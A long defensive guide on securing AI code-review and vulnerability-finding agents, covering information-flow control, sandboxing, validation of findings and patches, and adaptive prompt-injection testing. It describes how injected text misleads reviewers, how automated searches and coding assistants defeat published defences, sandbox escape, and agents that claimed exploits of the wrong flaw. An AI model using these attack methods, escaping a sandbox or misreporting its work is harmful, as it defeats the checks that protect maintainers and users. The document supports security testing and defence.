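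A simpler pipeline can follow the same principle without CaMeL. The developer writes each agent's instructions in advance, and the harness passes on earlier results only as data. Any model that reads those results is reading untrusted text, so it should have no tools that could do harm either.

### FIDES: labels that travel with the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets a model plan as it goes but tracks where everything in its context came from. Each piece of data has an integrity label and a confidentiality label. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and anything derived partly from untrusted data is untrusted. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data. If A, B and C may read one file and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text that combines them.

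The harness checks the labels before each tool call. One policy allows an action with consequences only if the decision to take it and the values it uses are all trusted. A second policy allows data to leave only if everyone who could receive it is on the data's list of permitted readers. In a scanner, this policy could protect unpatched findings. If only the maintainers may read an old finding, any text derived from it has the same restriction, and the harness will refuse to post that text in a public comment.

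These rules would soon stop an ordinary agent from working, because reading one outside document makes its whole context untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in a variable and showing the planner only the variable's name. The planner can ask a model without tools a question about the contents and limit the answer to yes or no. The answer is still untrusted, but its label records that it is only a yes or no, so a policy that rejects untrusted free text can accept it.

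Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo in May 2025. The completion rates below are simple averages of their results for the four kinds of task.

| Design | Successful injections | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES, no policies | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with policies | 0 | 50% |

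The policies stopped the attacks with either planner, and hiding text in variables recovered some of the lost usefulness. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES's advantage over an ordinary agent under the same policies grew from 8 points to 16. Stronger models may do even better, as they did with CaMeL, but these figures don't show how much better.

Two details make the results less relevant to a code reviewer. Costa and colleagues did not test answers restricted to fixed types, because most of the tasks didn't need them. They also excluded some attacks that AgentDojo had counted as successful, including some that changed the agent's text without changing its actions or leaking confidential data. Excluding them makes sense for an office assistant, but in a scanner the same kind of attack could hide a vulnerability.

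### Where these designs fit code analysis badly

A code reviewer decides what to read next based on what it has just read. When it opens a function that calls another, for example, it must decide whether to follow the call. Costa and colleagues call a task data dependent if no single sequence of actions and final answer would work for every possible input. They classify 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks and 43.8% of its banking tasks as data dependent. Almost any serious code review would also be data dependent, so a planner that had to write its program before reading the code would need to anticipate every possible route through it.

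Peters-Gill and colleagues observed a related failure. When an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates, it sometimes returned data for similar ones, and the program continued without detecting the substitution. A code reader could likewise examine the wrong one of two functions with the same name, and the program would record the other as safe. The code reader should therefore return the file and lines it examined, and the harness should compare them with the request.

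A practical solution is to let the model explore freely, but only with tools that can't cause harm. If it can only list, search and read files in a fixed copy of the code, an injection can waste time or lead it to irrelevant files, but can't make it change or send anything. Because these limits apply to the whole exploration, nobody has to plan the individual steps in advance.

The steps outside that boundary are the same for every change, so the developer can write them once as ordinary code. The program fetches the change, starts the reader, checks the fields it returns and posts the result. This fixes the sequence of actions as firmly as CaMeL would, without a planning model that might be slow or make mistakes. CaMeL is more useful for an assistant that receives a different request each time, such as one that answers analysts' questions.

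None of these designs prevents a false verdict. A policy in FIDES can accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer because one bit is too small to contain an instruction. But in a code review, an attacker may only need to change that one bit, since the answer to "is this change dangerous?" determines whether anyone examines the change further.

The map-reduce pattern can at least limit the effect of a false verdict. If a separate model instance reads each file, misleading text in one file can't make another instance overlook a flaw elsewhere. But many flaws involve several files, and separate instances would miss some of them. For a review bot, a sensible compromise is to use one instance for each proposed change, so that a stranger can affect only the review of their own change.

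### What the sandbox must guarantee

A model that can only read files may not need much of a sandbox. Any component that builds the project, runs its tests or opens its files with complicated tools needs a strong one, because it may end up running the attacker's code.

The harness should run the agent's loop outside the sandbox and run only the risky commands inside it. The harness can then hold the model's API key and call the model itself, so the sandbox needs neither the key nor a connection to the model provider. The harness should treat all output from the sandbox as untrusted and limit its size and format.

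The sandbox should not contain secrets or give access to less obvious sources of them, such as saved Git logins or the internal address from which a cloud machine can request credentials. A sandbox with a copy of private code still holds something worth stealing, even if it contains no passwords.

Outbound network access, including domain-name lookups, should be off by default. As with a penetration-testing agent, approved packages should be downloaded beforehand by a job that does not run their installation scripts. If a test needs a network service, a local imitation is safer than an opening in the firewall.

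Each job needs its own environment, which the operator destroys afterwards. Maloyan and Namiot recommend a separate container for each project, with an explicit list of the files it can reach. This isn't enough for a public repository, because two strangers' changes belong to the same project, and the first could leave something behind that affects the review of the second. For the same reason, jobs should not share a writable cache, disk or notes file. Starting from a clean image each time makes builds slower, but the operator can prepare the image in advance from trusted code.

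The tools inside the sandbox should be able to do as little as possible. For example, the standard command `find` locates files but can also run a program on each one, so Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest replacing it with a tool that only searches. The sandbox also needs limits on time, memory and disk space, and nothing inside it should be able to change its settings.

### When the attacker escapes

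The AI Now Institute is right that nobody should treat a sandbox as impenetrable. It explains that an attacker whose code is already running could identify the type of sandbox, then exploit a flaw in that type to escape, for example by writing to a configuration file.

A designer can limit the damage from a sandbox escape by running the sandbox on a machine that holds nothing valuable. On a developer's laptop, an attacker who escapes may find email, source code and the keys to production systems. On a machine created for a single review of public code, the attacker would find only that code, with no credentials and no route to the internal network. To reach anything valuable, they would need to exploit a further vulnerability before the job ended and the operator deleted the machine.

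Running several jobs on one host makes this protection much weaker, because an attacker who escapes one container may be able to reach the others. Giving each job its own small virtual machine separates jobs more strongly than containers do, since containers on a host share its operating system kernel. The firewall should also be outside the machine.

For most organisations, an escape into an empty machine is an acceptable risk. A power station operator that can't accept that risk but doesn't want to follow AI Now's stricter advice could have the reviews done somewhere with no connection to the plant.

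### The example reviewer, redesigned

The unsafe reviewer in the earlier example had a shell with internet access, a repository token, a model API key and permission to comment, and it kept notes between reviews. The redesign splits these powers among separate stages, so no stage that reads a stranger's text also holds anything worth stealing.

A small program from the main branch fetches the proposed change as files without running any of them. The model gets a read-only copy of those files and of the main branch, with tools to list, search and read them, but no shell. The harness loads guidance from the maintainers' instruction file on the main branch, so the version of that file in the proposed change is only another file to review.

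A relay like the one described for build pipelines keeps the API key and limits the number of calls for each change. The reader has no repository token because it can copy a public repository without one.

The project's tests run in a separate sandbox that meets the requirements above. The sandbox returns how many tests passed and failed and whether the program crashed. The stranger's code runs alongside the tests and could fake a pass, so maintainers should treat the result as information rather than proof. A static analyser runs in another sandbox with settings from the main branch.

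A separate posting job then publishes the checked fields, as in the build-pipeline procedure. It comments only on lines the stranger changed and stops after a fixed number of comments. If the reader reports an older flaw elsewhere in the code, the finding goes into a private report for the maintainers. The bot's review never counts as an approval.

| Dangerous path in the original | What changes | Result | What the project loses |
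|---|---|---|---|
| False reassurance hides a vulnerability | Nothing that prevents it | Remains | Nothing |
| Harmless code sets off many warnings | Limit on public comments | Reduced | Some real findings appear only in the private report |
| Planted text gets the agent to use the shell | No shell | Closed | The model can't test its own suspicions |
| Planted text leaks the API key or token | Neither is within the model's reach | Closed | Some speed, and a relay to maintain |
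| Tests, build scripts or dependencies run hostile code | Disposable sandbox without secrets or outbound access | Code still runs, but has little to steal | Tests that need outside services |
| Instruction file in the change guides the model | Guidance comes from the main branch | Closed | Contributors can't try out new guidance |
| Hijacked agent pushes a harmful patch | No write access to the code | Closed | Automatic fixes |
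| Notes carry planted text into later reviews | No notes between reviews | Closed | The bot repeats old mistakes |
| Comment or log reveals an unpatched flaw | Older findings go only to maintainers | Mostly closed | Contributors don't learn about related flaws |

The redesigned bot may be slightly worse at finding vulnerabilities. It can't run the program to confirm a suspected vulnerability, and it has no record that the maintainers rejected the same warning last week. Maintainers can restore some of that knowledge by adding a short list of known false alarms, written by a person, to the instruction file. They still need their other checks before merging, because a false reassurance in the code can mislead the new bot as easily as the old one.

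The model's explanations go only into the private report. A stranger may have influenced every sentence in that report, so it should appear as plain text, without working links or images. A maintainer who pastes it into a coding agent and asks for a fix would give the stranger's words to an agent that has a shell and the maintainer's permissions.

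## Validating findings and patches before acting on them

A maintainer who opens the redesigned reviewer's private report still has to check whether the flaws in it exist. The model may have misread the code or relied on something an attacker wrote, and its explanation will sound just as confident when the finding is wrong.

Validation is an independent check of a finding or a patch, such as running the program to see whether the fault occurs. It can remove most false alarms, but it can't reveal a vulnerability the model never reported.

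### One model, one fault, different results

Repeating a scan can change its result. In May 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan ran three models 100 times each on a Linux kernel flaw he had already found. OpenAI's o3 found it in 8 runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in none, according to Beebom's *OpenAI’s o3 AI Found a Zero-Day Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel*. If each run of o3 had an independent 8% chance of finding the flaw, 10 runs would have a 57% chance of finding it at least once, and 28 runs would have a 90% chance.

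These models are old, and in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan used o3 without tools or a harness. Current scanners should do much better, but Anthropic warns that two scans of the same code can still differ.

Agreement between runs can help a team decide what to check first, but a lack of agreement is a poor reason to reject a finding. In Heelan's test, keeping only the findings that most runs agreed on would have discarded a real vulnerability. During these tests, o3 also reported a flaw that Heelan hadn't known about, which the kernel's developers then patched. An automatic benchmark that accepted only the expected answer would have scored that finding as a false alarm.

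### What false reports cost curl

The curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data over networks, had paid outsiders for vulnerability reports since 2019. During 2025 it began to receive many worthless reports written with AI. In January 2026, seven submissions arrived within 16 hours, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*. Daniel Stenberg, the project's lead developer, ended the payments on 31 January, as he announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026).

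A reporter can produce a false report in minutes, but the maintainers may need hours to disprove it. LWN's *Stenberg* quotes him on the mental toll and the wasted time. He had tried other remedies first. According to LWN, a form asking reporters to declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only a little.

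The reports then improved, but the workload grew. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that worthless submissions had stopped being a problem by the spring, but reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate. By late May the team was receiving more than one report a day, most of them long and detailed, according to a post that Willison (2026) quotes in *26th May 2026*.

Most of these better reports still did not describe a vulnerability. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, writes that the team confirmed one of the seven that arrived in one week in April. He adds that recent reports often turned out to describe ordinary bugs or unclear documentation. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* puts the confirmed share at 15% to 16%, which fits that week. Pinggy's *curl's Summer of Bliss* (2026) gives a figure below 5%, possibly from the worst period. Pinggy also reports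 that the team has seven maintainers and planned to accept no security reports between 1 July and 3 August.

Maintainers still have to check findings that a model says it has confirmed. In May 2026, curl received a report from a scan with Anthropic's Mythos model. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in 178,000 lines of code, which the model had confirmed by rereading the source. After several hours of investigation, curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three were false positives about behaviour that the documentation already described, and the fifth was a bug but not a vulnerability.

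Stenberg considers AI analysers much better than traditional ones at finding security flaws. The same report described about 20 other bugs with hardly any false positives, and earlier AI scans had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl. His experience is a good reason to record what "confirmed" means for each finding, since an input that crashes a clean build is far stronger evidence than a model's second reading of the code.

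### Why rare faults produce mostly false alarms

Even a fairly accurate detector gives mostly false alarms when vulnerabilities are rare. Suppose 20 of a project's 10,000 functions are vulnerable, and a model flags 90% of the vulnerable functions and 5% of the safe ones. It finds 18 vulnerabilities, misses 2 and raises 499 false alarms, so only about 3.5% of its warnings are correct.

The team then adds a validator that passes 80% of the true findings and 0.5% of the false alarms.

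| | Before validation | After validation |
|---|---|---|
| Real vulnerabilities in the report | 18 | About 14 |
| False alarms in the report | 499 | 2 or 3 |
| Share of findings that are correct | 3.5% | About 85% |
| Vulnerabilities missing from the report | 2 | About 6 |

The maintainers now have about 17 findings to read instead of 517, and most are real. But the number of missed vulnerabilities has risen from 2 to about 6, because the validator rejected about 4 that the model had found. Less than 1% of the roughly 500 rejected findings are real, so nobody is likely to read them all. The harness should still keep the rejected findings, marked "unconfirmed", and validate them again when the code changes or a better validator becomes available.

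The result also depends on how much of the code is vulnerable. If only 2 of the 10,000 functions were vulnerable, the same model and validator would leave an average of 1.4 real findings and 2.5 false ones. Most of the findings that passed validation would then be wrong, even though the model and validator were as accurate as before. A scanner may therefore report a larger share of false findings on a heavily audited project such as curl than on neglected code. Buyers should ask what code a vendor used to measure its false positives.

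The arithmetic assumes that the validator judges a false alarm equally well whatever caused it. If one misleading comment can deceive both the model and the validator, the validator will let through more than 0.5% of the resulting false alarms. If an attacker has caused the model to miss a vulnerability, the validator never receives it.

### What each check can establish

| Check | What a positive result shows | What a negative result leaves open | How an attacker can influence it |
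|---|---|---|---|
| Static analyser agrees | The code matches a pattern that often means a fault | The analyser may have no rule for this fault | Obfuscated code, or settings and comments that suppress warnings |
| An input reproduces the fault | The program misbehaves on that input | The agent may not have found the right input or configuration | Code that behaves differently during a test |
| Memory-error detector reports an error | The program used memory incorrectly | Faults of other kinds, and code that never ran | Build settings that exclude some of the code |
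| A test fails | The program breaks a rule that somebody wrote down | Anything the tests don't cover | Tests that arrive with the proposed change |
| A second model agrees | Another reading led to the same conclusion | Both models may have made the same mistake | The text that misled the first model |

An input that reproduces the fault is usually the strongest evidence, because it doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the code. It works especially well with a memory-error detector, which adds checks to a program during compilation. These checks stop the program when it writes outside a block of memory or uses memory it has already released. Without them, the program might keep running after the error.

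A memory-error detector can't detect a missing permission check, because a program can show one customer another customer's invoices without misusing memory. To test for such faults, somebody first has to state the rule, in this case that customers may see only their own invoices. The harness can then log in as one test customer, request another's invoice and check whether the program denies the request.

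A reproducible fault isn't always a vulnerability. An agent can crash an internal function by calling it directly with data that the rest of the program would never pass to it, but an outsider couldn't cause that crash. The harness should therefore send the input through an interface that outsiders can reach, using a clean build that the agent can't edit. It should also check whether the run succeeded without relying on the agent's account, which is model output and may be wrong. These checks need to run in an isolated environment like the one described in the previous section.

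A second model costs little to run and can catch careless mistakes, but it reads the same text as the first, so an attack hidden in that text could fool both. The Friendly Fire attack worked unchanged on models from two companies, so using a second model from a different company is not enough protection. Models may also judge their own work differently from other work. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model each grade both models' patches. They averaged the two grades because the models differed systematically in how they graded their own patches.

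The second model is more useful if it receives different evidence or a different task. For example, it could read the code without comments or look for a reason the reported fault can't occur. If it finds one in the code, a person can check that point quickly, but the harness should leave the finding open if the reason comes from a comment.

Checks that can delete a finding are the most useful to an attacker. If a static analyser or a second model disagrees with a finding, the system should lower its priority or mark it as unconfirmed rather than delete it, at least for code from strangers. Agreement can safely raise a finding's priority. An attacker can also create false findings by submitting harmless code that crashes on purpose, which passes a simple reproduction test and wastes the maintainers' time. Requiring a fault to cross a security boundary, such as giving an ordinary user access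 to an administrator's files, removes many of these false findings.

### OpenAI's Linux pipeline, stage by stage

OpenAI applied several of these checks to the Linux kernel in mid-October 2026, with an unreleased model, and described the run on 4 November in *A thousand fewer paths to root*. The stage figures below come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026).

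| Stage | What the agents or researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scouting | Agents selected security-relevant code that users with few privileges can reach | About 7% of the code |
| Analysis | Other agents searched that code for faults | 2,308 candidates in 12 hours |
| Reproduction | Triage agents tried to trigger each fault in an isolated virtual machine | 1,724 reproduced in 30 hours |
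| Exploitation | Agents attacked a standard Linux system with its normal protections on | 1,169 working exploits that gave full control, and 291 demonstrations of leaked information |
| Grouping | OpenAI combined exploits that used the same flaw | 948 distinct vulnerabilities |
| Patch generation | Agents wrote a patch for each flaw | 948 proposed patches |
| Human review | Researchers check each exploit, patch and severity rating before reporting it | Hundreds of reports sent so far |

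The run cost $1,213,430 in API credits, or about $1,280 for each of the 948 flaws, not counting the salaries of the people who reviewed the results. OpenAI said finding candidates was not the difficult part, because the agents produced far more than its researchers could check by hand. The reproduction stage made the list manageable and gave maintainers better evidence than a written argument.

The triage agents could not trigger 584 of the candidates, but the model seems to have been wrong about few of them. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, incorrect analysis apparently accounted for just 3% of the remaining findings, or about 18 candidates if that refers to the 584. Some of the others could be real faults that need unusual hardware or precise timing, and a pipeline that deleted every candidate it failed to reproduce would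 lose those faults.

Working exploits could also be misleading. In an early run, agents claimed 200 of them, but human reviewers found that 20 used an unknown flaw instead of the assigned one. If the reviewers had checked only whether the agent gained full control, they would have passed all 200. The maintainers might then have fixed the assigned flaw and left the one the exploit used. OpenAI tightened the agents' instructions and added an independent check that each exploit used the assigned flaw.

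Some news coverage wrongly described the 948 flaws as patched. TechRadar wrote in a headline that the model had "found and patched" nearly 1,000, and The Indian Express wrote that the pipeline had "validated and patched" them. OpenAI itself says it generated patches. When the scan and manual analysis ended after ten days, the kernel's developers had merged fixes for 61 of the flaws, about 6%. Another 43 had patches in staging, and 299 were under public discussion. The 61 fixes may not all be due to OpenAI, since other people were reporting kernel flaws at the same time.

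OpenAI's claim about the patches is also more cautious than the headlines. It believes AI-written patches can be correct and withstand variations of an attack "with human expert-guided iteration". It told the model to run static checks on each patch, follow the style of nearby code and look for other versions of the same fault. None of this coverage gives the share of the 948 patches that fully removed the fault.

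The working exploits are much stronger evidence than a count of warnings, although OpenAI ran the test on its own model and has an interest in the result. As with CyberGym, the results don't show how the agents would perform on code written to trick them.

### Models combined with conventional tools

The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, provides similar evidence. Teams built automated systems that used language models to find vulnerabilities and produce inputs that triggered them, starting from the code changes that had introduced the vulnerabilities. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) concludes from the competition that such systems can outperform traditional methods on large codebases.

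A fuzzer may never produce valid input for a complicated file format by chance, but a model can read the code that parses the format and suggest a starting input for the fuzzer to vary. Running the program then shows whether the fault exists, so the model can make many wrong guesses without producing a false report. However, the competition's overall success does not show how much each part contributed. *Patch-to-PoC* also notes that most such research has dealt with ordinary applications and very little with the Linux kernel.

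### Vulnerabilities that never reach the validator

OpenAI's scouting agents skipped about 93% of the kernel. This was a sensible use of the budget, but no later stage could find a fault in that code. The 75% reproduction rate also doesn't measure how many faults the analysts missed in the code they did read, since a pipeline could reproduce every candidate it found and still miss most of the vulnerabilities.

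A team can roughly estimate how many faults a model misses by comparing its findings with those of an independent search. Suppose a fuzzing campaign finds ten faults, and a model that hasn't seen the results finds six of them. The model missed 40% of the faults that fuzzing found, and it probably missed a larger share of the faults that are harder to find, because both methods tend to find the same easy ones. The team can learn almost nothing from this comparison about a vulnerability that an attacker has deliberately hidden from the model.

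Until a team has measured how often its system misses vulnerabilities, the report should state which code the model read and which checks ran. The harness's results can support "no confirmed findings in these 40 files" but not "no vulnerabilities".

### Patches that pass the tests and leave the fault

A patch can stop the known attack without removing the fault. The best figures on this come from 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), which summarises work by Mierczuk and colleagues at the company. They chose six serious, recently disclosed vulnerabilities in open-source software, including Chrome and the Linux kernel. Each fix required changes in several places. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 6,480 patches in total, from instructions that varied in quality and accuracy. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which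 the model appeared to have looked up the official fix.

| Result | Share of the remaining 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Removed the vulnerability and changed nothing else | 26.0% |
| Removed it but changed how the program should behave | 20.1% |
| Left it in place, added a new vulnerability, or both | 53.9% |

The researchers had expected a success rate above 67%. Some of the patches in the middle row rejected valid input along with malicious input, which users would experience as a new bug.

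More than a third of the patches in the first two rows were also fragile, because they blocked the route to the dangerous code without making that code safe. In Spring AI, a Java library, text from visitors could reach a component that ran it as a command. Both models often neutralised certain characters in the text, whereas a sound fix would have replaced the component with a restricted one. Neutralising characters can stop the attack in the bug report but still let other attacks through.

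In eSecurityPlanet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, Keith Hoodlet, one of the researchers, says that only about 17% of the clean patches addressed the root cause. That is hard to reconcile with the published share of fragile patches. Two-thirds of 26% is about 17%, so his figure may be a share of all 6,080 patches rather than of the clean ones.

The results varied widely across the six vulnerabilities, and the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult ones. A missing length check in a single function should be easier to fix. The models ran at their default effort settings, and models did most of the grading, with people reviewing the disagreements. 1Password acknowledges feedback that its constraints may have limited the tools. The percentages are therefore a reason to be careful with complicated fixes, but they don't predict the results for every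 patch.

Writing a patch now costs much less than checking it. An attempt, including automatic validation, cost an average of $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8. Neither figure includes confirming that the patch closes every route to the fault. Anthropic told the researchers that verification should rely on running the code, with experts as the final reviewers. Mierczuk and colleagues likewise recommend tight constraints and oversight by engineers who know the code.

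### Bug reports that steer the repair

An automatic repair system often starts from a report that a stranger wrote. The report can describe a real fault but give the wrong cause, so the system changes the wrong code. It can also present a security check as a bug and ask the system to remove it. In either case the repair agent does its assigned job and runs no suspicious command, so limits on its tools won't prevent the harm.

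In the 1Password study, 31% of the patches were clean when the information provided about the vulnerability and its fix was accurate. The share fell to 15% when that information included the wrong cause or the wrong direction for the fix.

The wrong guidance was meant to imitate an honest mistake, so these rates do not measure how often an attack would succeed. An attacker would choose an error that leads to a particular weakness and could revise the report after seeing the patch. But many of the failed patches would have been useless to an attacker, or a reviewer would have noticed them. The result still shows that a repair agent with access to the code does not reliably correct a false explanation of the fault.

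The harness can reduce this risk by reproducing the fault before any repair begins. It should then give the repair agent the input and the harness's own record of the run, but withhold the reporter's explanation. A separate model can work out the cause from the code. If its answer differs from the reporter's, a person should decide which is right. Withholding the explanation loses some of an expert reporter's help, so a team might make an exception for reporters it knows. If nobody can reproduce the fault, the system should not patch it automatically.

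The harness should run the input that triggered the vulnerability on clean builds with and without the patch. It should then try many variations of that input, because a fragile patch may block only the original example. It should also run the project's existing tests from the main branch, and the repair agent should not have permission to edit them. The harness should test ordinary, valid input just as carefully, because a fifth of the 1Password patches fixed the vulnerability but changed something else.

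An engineer who knows the code should then read the patch and judge whether the dangerous operation is still there. In an emergency, a patch that only blocks the known attack can be worth releasing while the team works on a better one. The finding should stay open until the better patch is in place.

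## Measuring robustness against attackers who adapt

A team that has removed shell access from the model that reads code, and that validates the model's findings, still has to attack its own system to learn how often an attacker could cause a wrong verdict or an unwanted action. The order of the testing steps matters because careless testing can make a useless attack look effective or a weak defence look strong.

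### Running the test

The team first writes down what the attacker wants, in a form the harness can check. A goal like "mislead the reviewer" is too vague, but the harness can check whether a review contains a finding for a particular planted flaw, or whether a decoy password has turned up outside the sandbox. Checks like these are safer than asking a model to judge the result. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Attacker Moves Second* that an attack can fool the grading model too, and they checked their own successful attacks by hand.

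The team also states what the attacker can see. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. At the highest level, the attacker has the model itself and can inspect its internal calculations. At the middle level, the attacker sees the model's answers and their probability scores. At the lowest level, the attacker sees only the answers.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that machine-learning researchers call an attacker adaptive if the attacker knows the defence, while security specialists use the word for one who keeps refining the attack against the target. A thorough test includes both.

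An attack can succeed much more often when the attacker knows how the defence works. The MELON defence runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool call in both runs. Nasr and colleagues used an automated search that got past MELON 76% of the time without information about how it worked, and 95% of the time with full details of the method. Anyone who buys a scanner can study it, so testers should be able to read its prompts and the harness's code.

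Next, the team measures how the system performs without attacks, on both safe and vulnerable code, and records missed flaws and false alarms. It then attacks only the cases that the system handled correctly. If the reviewer would have missed a flaw anyway, the miss can't be credited to the attack, and testing an agent that can't do its job on clean data reveals little about hijacking.

Selecting cases this way can produce false successes because a model's output varies. Suppose a reviewer finds each of 50 flaws in 80% of its runs. One clean run finds about 40. If the team then adds a comment that has no effect and retests those 40, the reviewer will miss about 8, and the comment will appear to have a 20% success rate. To avoid this, the team should also rerun the clean version, as often as the attacked version, and compare the results.

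The attacker then adapts, within a budget the team set in advance. A study by He and colleagues used two automated searches, each with about 250 attempts per task, in which one model rewrote the injection after a failure and another scored how close the agent had come to obeying it. Besides the number of attempts, the team should specify which models the attacker uses and how many hours of human work the budget includes.

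For a public review bot, the number of pull requests a stranger could open without attracting attention is too low a limit on attack attempts in a test, because the stranger may be able to practise on a private copy of the same product. Recording the success rate after 1, 10 and 100 attempts is more informative, since it also shows how much a limit on submissions would help.

Some of the budget should go to human testers. Nasr and colleagues held a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. This doesn't show that a single tester would do better than the search, because a crowd has an advantage over one program, but people evidently found attacks that the search missed.

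### What to count

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attack's stated goal. Studies of adaptive attacks often report the share of tasks broken instead, counting a task as broken if any of 250 attempts works. Both figures are useful, but comparing one with the other leads to the wrong conclusion.

For a code reviewer, the team should also measure the share of flaws the reviewer misses under attack minus the share it misses without an attack. The team should calculate this over all the flaws, including those the reviewer missed without an attack, because an attack can also draw attention to a flaw.

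McNemar's test estimates whether such a change could easily be chance. It compares two sets of verdicts on the same cases, using only the cases where the verdicts differ. If the attack had no effect, each of those cases would be equally likely to change in either direction.

Suppose a reviewer under attack misses six flaws it had found before and finds none it had missed. If the attack had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. All six would go the same way about 3% of the time (2 × ½⁶ = 0.031), so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the reviewer instead misses eight flaws it had found and finds two it had missed, the net change is still six, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time. The same calculation gives the p-value of 0.063 for five new misses in Thornton's paired experiment on comments.

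Each flaw should enter the test once, because ten rewordings of a comment on the same program are not independent cases, and counting them separately makes the result look far more certain than it is. If the team has run each case several times, it can use the majority verdict. It should also retest the newly missed flaws, whatever the p-value, to check whether the same comment hides them again.

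The team should also report how much work the system still does under attack, since a system that refuses every task would resist every attack. In tests by He and colleagues, a filter called PromptGuard was used on an agent running Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Under one kind of attack, only 0.24% of the injections succeeded. But the agent completed 16% of its tasks, compared with 64% on clean data, because the harness discarded everything the filter flagged. An attacker could use the same behaviour to stop a code scanner from reading a file.

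A high completion rate can also be misleading, because an agent can finish the user's task and carry out the attacker's as well. The most informative single figure is the share of runs in which the agent completed the user's task and the attack failed. For an automated code reviewer, the team should report how many of the other flaws in the change the reviewer still found, how many false alarms it raised, and how often it returned no usable verdict.

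### What a handful of failed attacks can show

When every attack fails, how much the team learns depends on the number of attempts. NebuSec's direct prompt injections against ARTEX failed in all 8 attempts. If the true success rate were 31%, eight independent attempts would still all fail about 5% of the time (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). At the usual 95% confidence level, the result therefore rules out only success rates above about 31%. Ruling out rates above 1% would take 299 attempts without a success.

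Even a 1% attack success rate may be too high. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). An attacker who learns from each failure could do better.

Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. But a 1% average could mean that an attacker can reliably hide one flaw in a hundred but not the other 99. The team should therefore publish results for each case beside the average. It should also spread its attempts over many flaws, because three hundred attempts on three flaws reveal very little about a fourth.

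### Defences that passed fixed tests

The best evidence that testing against fixed attacks is misleading comes from the study mentioned earlier, in which Nasr and colleagues got past 12 defences. The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Three of the defences add wording to the prompt, three train the model on examples of attacks, four filter the text going into or out of the model, and two, including MELON, rely on a check hidden from the attacker.

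Two of the prompt-based defences let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, but an automated search that revised its attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Against Meta SecAlign, which trains the model, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The filter PIGuard did better than most, with attacks succeeding 71% of the time, lower than the 89% in Maloyan and Namiot's review.

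The search also received the filter's confidence score when it was attacking a filter. The aim was to find out whether each defence could fail, so the results don't show what resources an attack would need. Nasr and colleagues caution against ranking the defences by these figures, because the tests differed. All 12 defences are meant to stop an attack from reaching or influencing the model. None uses ordinary software to limit what the model can do once an attack has influenced it, so the results are not evidence against designs like CaMeL.

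Other studies have found similar results. *AutoPI* (2026) cites one in which attackers with full access to the model succeeded more than 50% of the time against each of the eight agent defences tested. He et al. compare two ways of training Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD and their own PIPETTE. Fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 0.52% of the time against SecOPD and 0.48% of the time against PIPETTE. But the stronger of the two adaptive searches broke 12 of 40 tasks with SecOPD and 2 of 40 with PIPETTE.

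An attacker may not need specialist skills to adapt to a defence. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* describes using coding assistants such as Claude Code against three defences, DataSentinel, MELON and DRIFT. The assistants read each defence's code, worked out its hidden prompts and assumptions, and wrote attacks tailored to them. This raised attack success rates by up to 50–60%, though it is unclear whether that means percentage points or a relative increase.

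A team can use the same method on its own product. The team should give the coding assistant the harness's code and a test copy with decoy credentials, in an environment that cannot reach real systems.

### When more attacks produced a weaker defence

Developers often harden a model by collecting attacks that work on it and training it to resist them. In November 2026, He et al. reported that a larger collection can produce a weaker defence. They ran automated attack tools on 560 practice tasks and trained the target model on every injection that worked. They then tried three unfamiliar attacks on 40 tasks from AgentDojo and took the highest of the three success rates as the worst case.

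The results below are for Qwen3-4B, which was trained in two ways. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for good results on its own attempts, while fine-tuning teaches it to copy recorded examples of good behaviour.

| Attack tool | Practice tasks broken | Attacks collected | Worst case after reinforcement learning | Worst case after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 33.4% | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% |
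| PISmith | 68.8% | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| PIPETTE's own tool | 70.5% | 8,299 | 20.0% | 2.5% |

PISmith broke twice as many practice tasks as RL-Hammer, but reinforcement learning on its larger collection of attacks left the model much easier to hijack. Repetition is probably the reason. Once a tool finds a technique that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, it can earn its reward by using that technique everywhere. Both tools encouraged variety but judged it by wording, so a tool can meet the requirement by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

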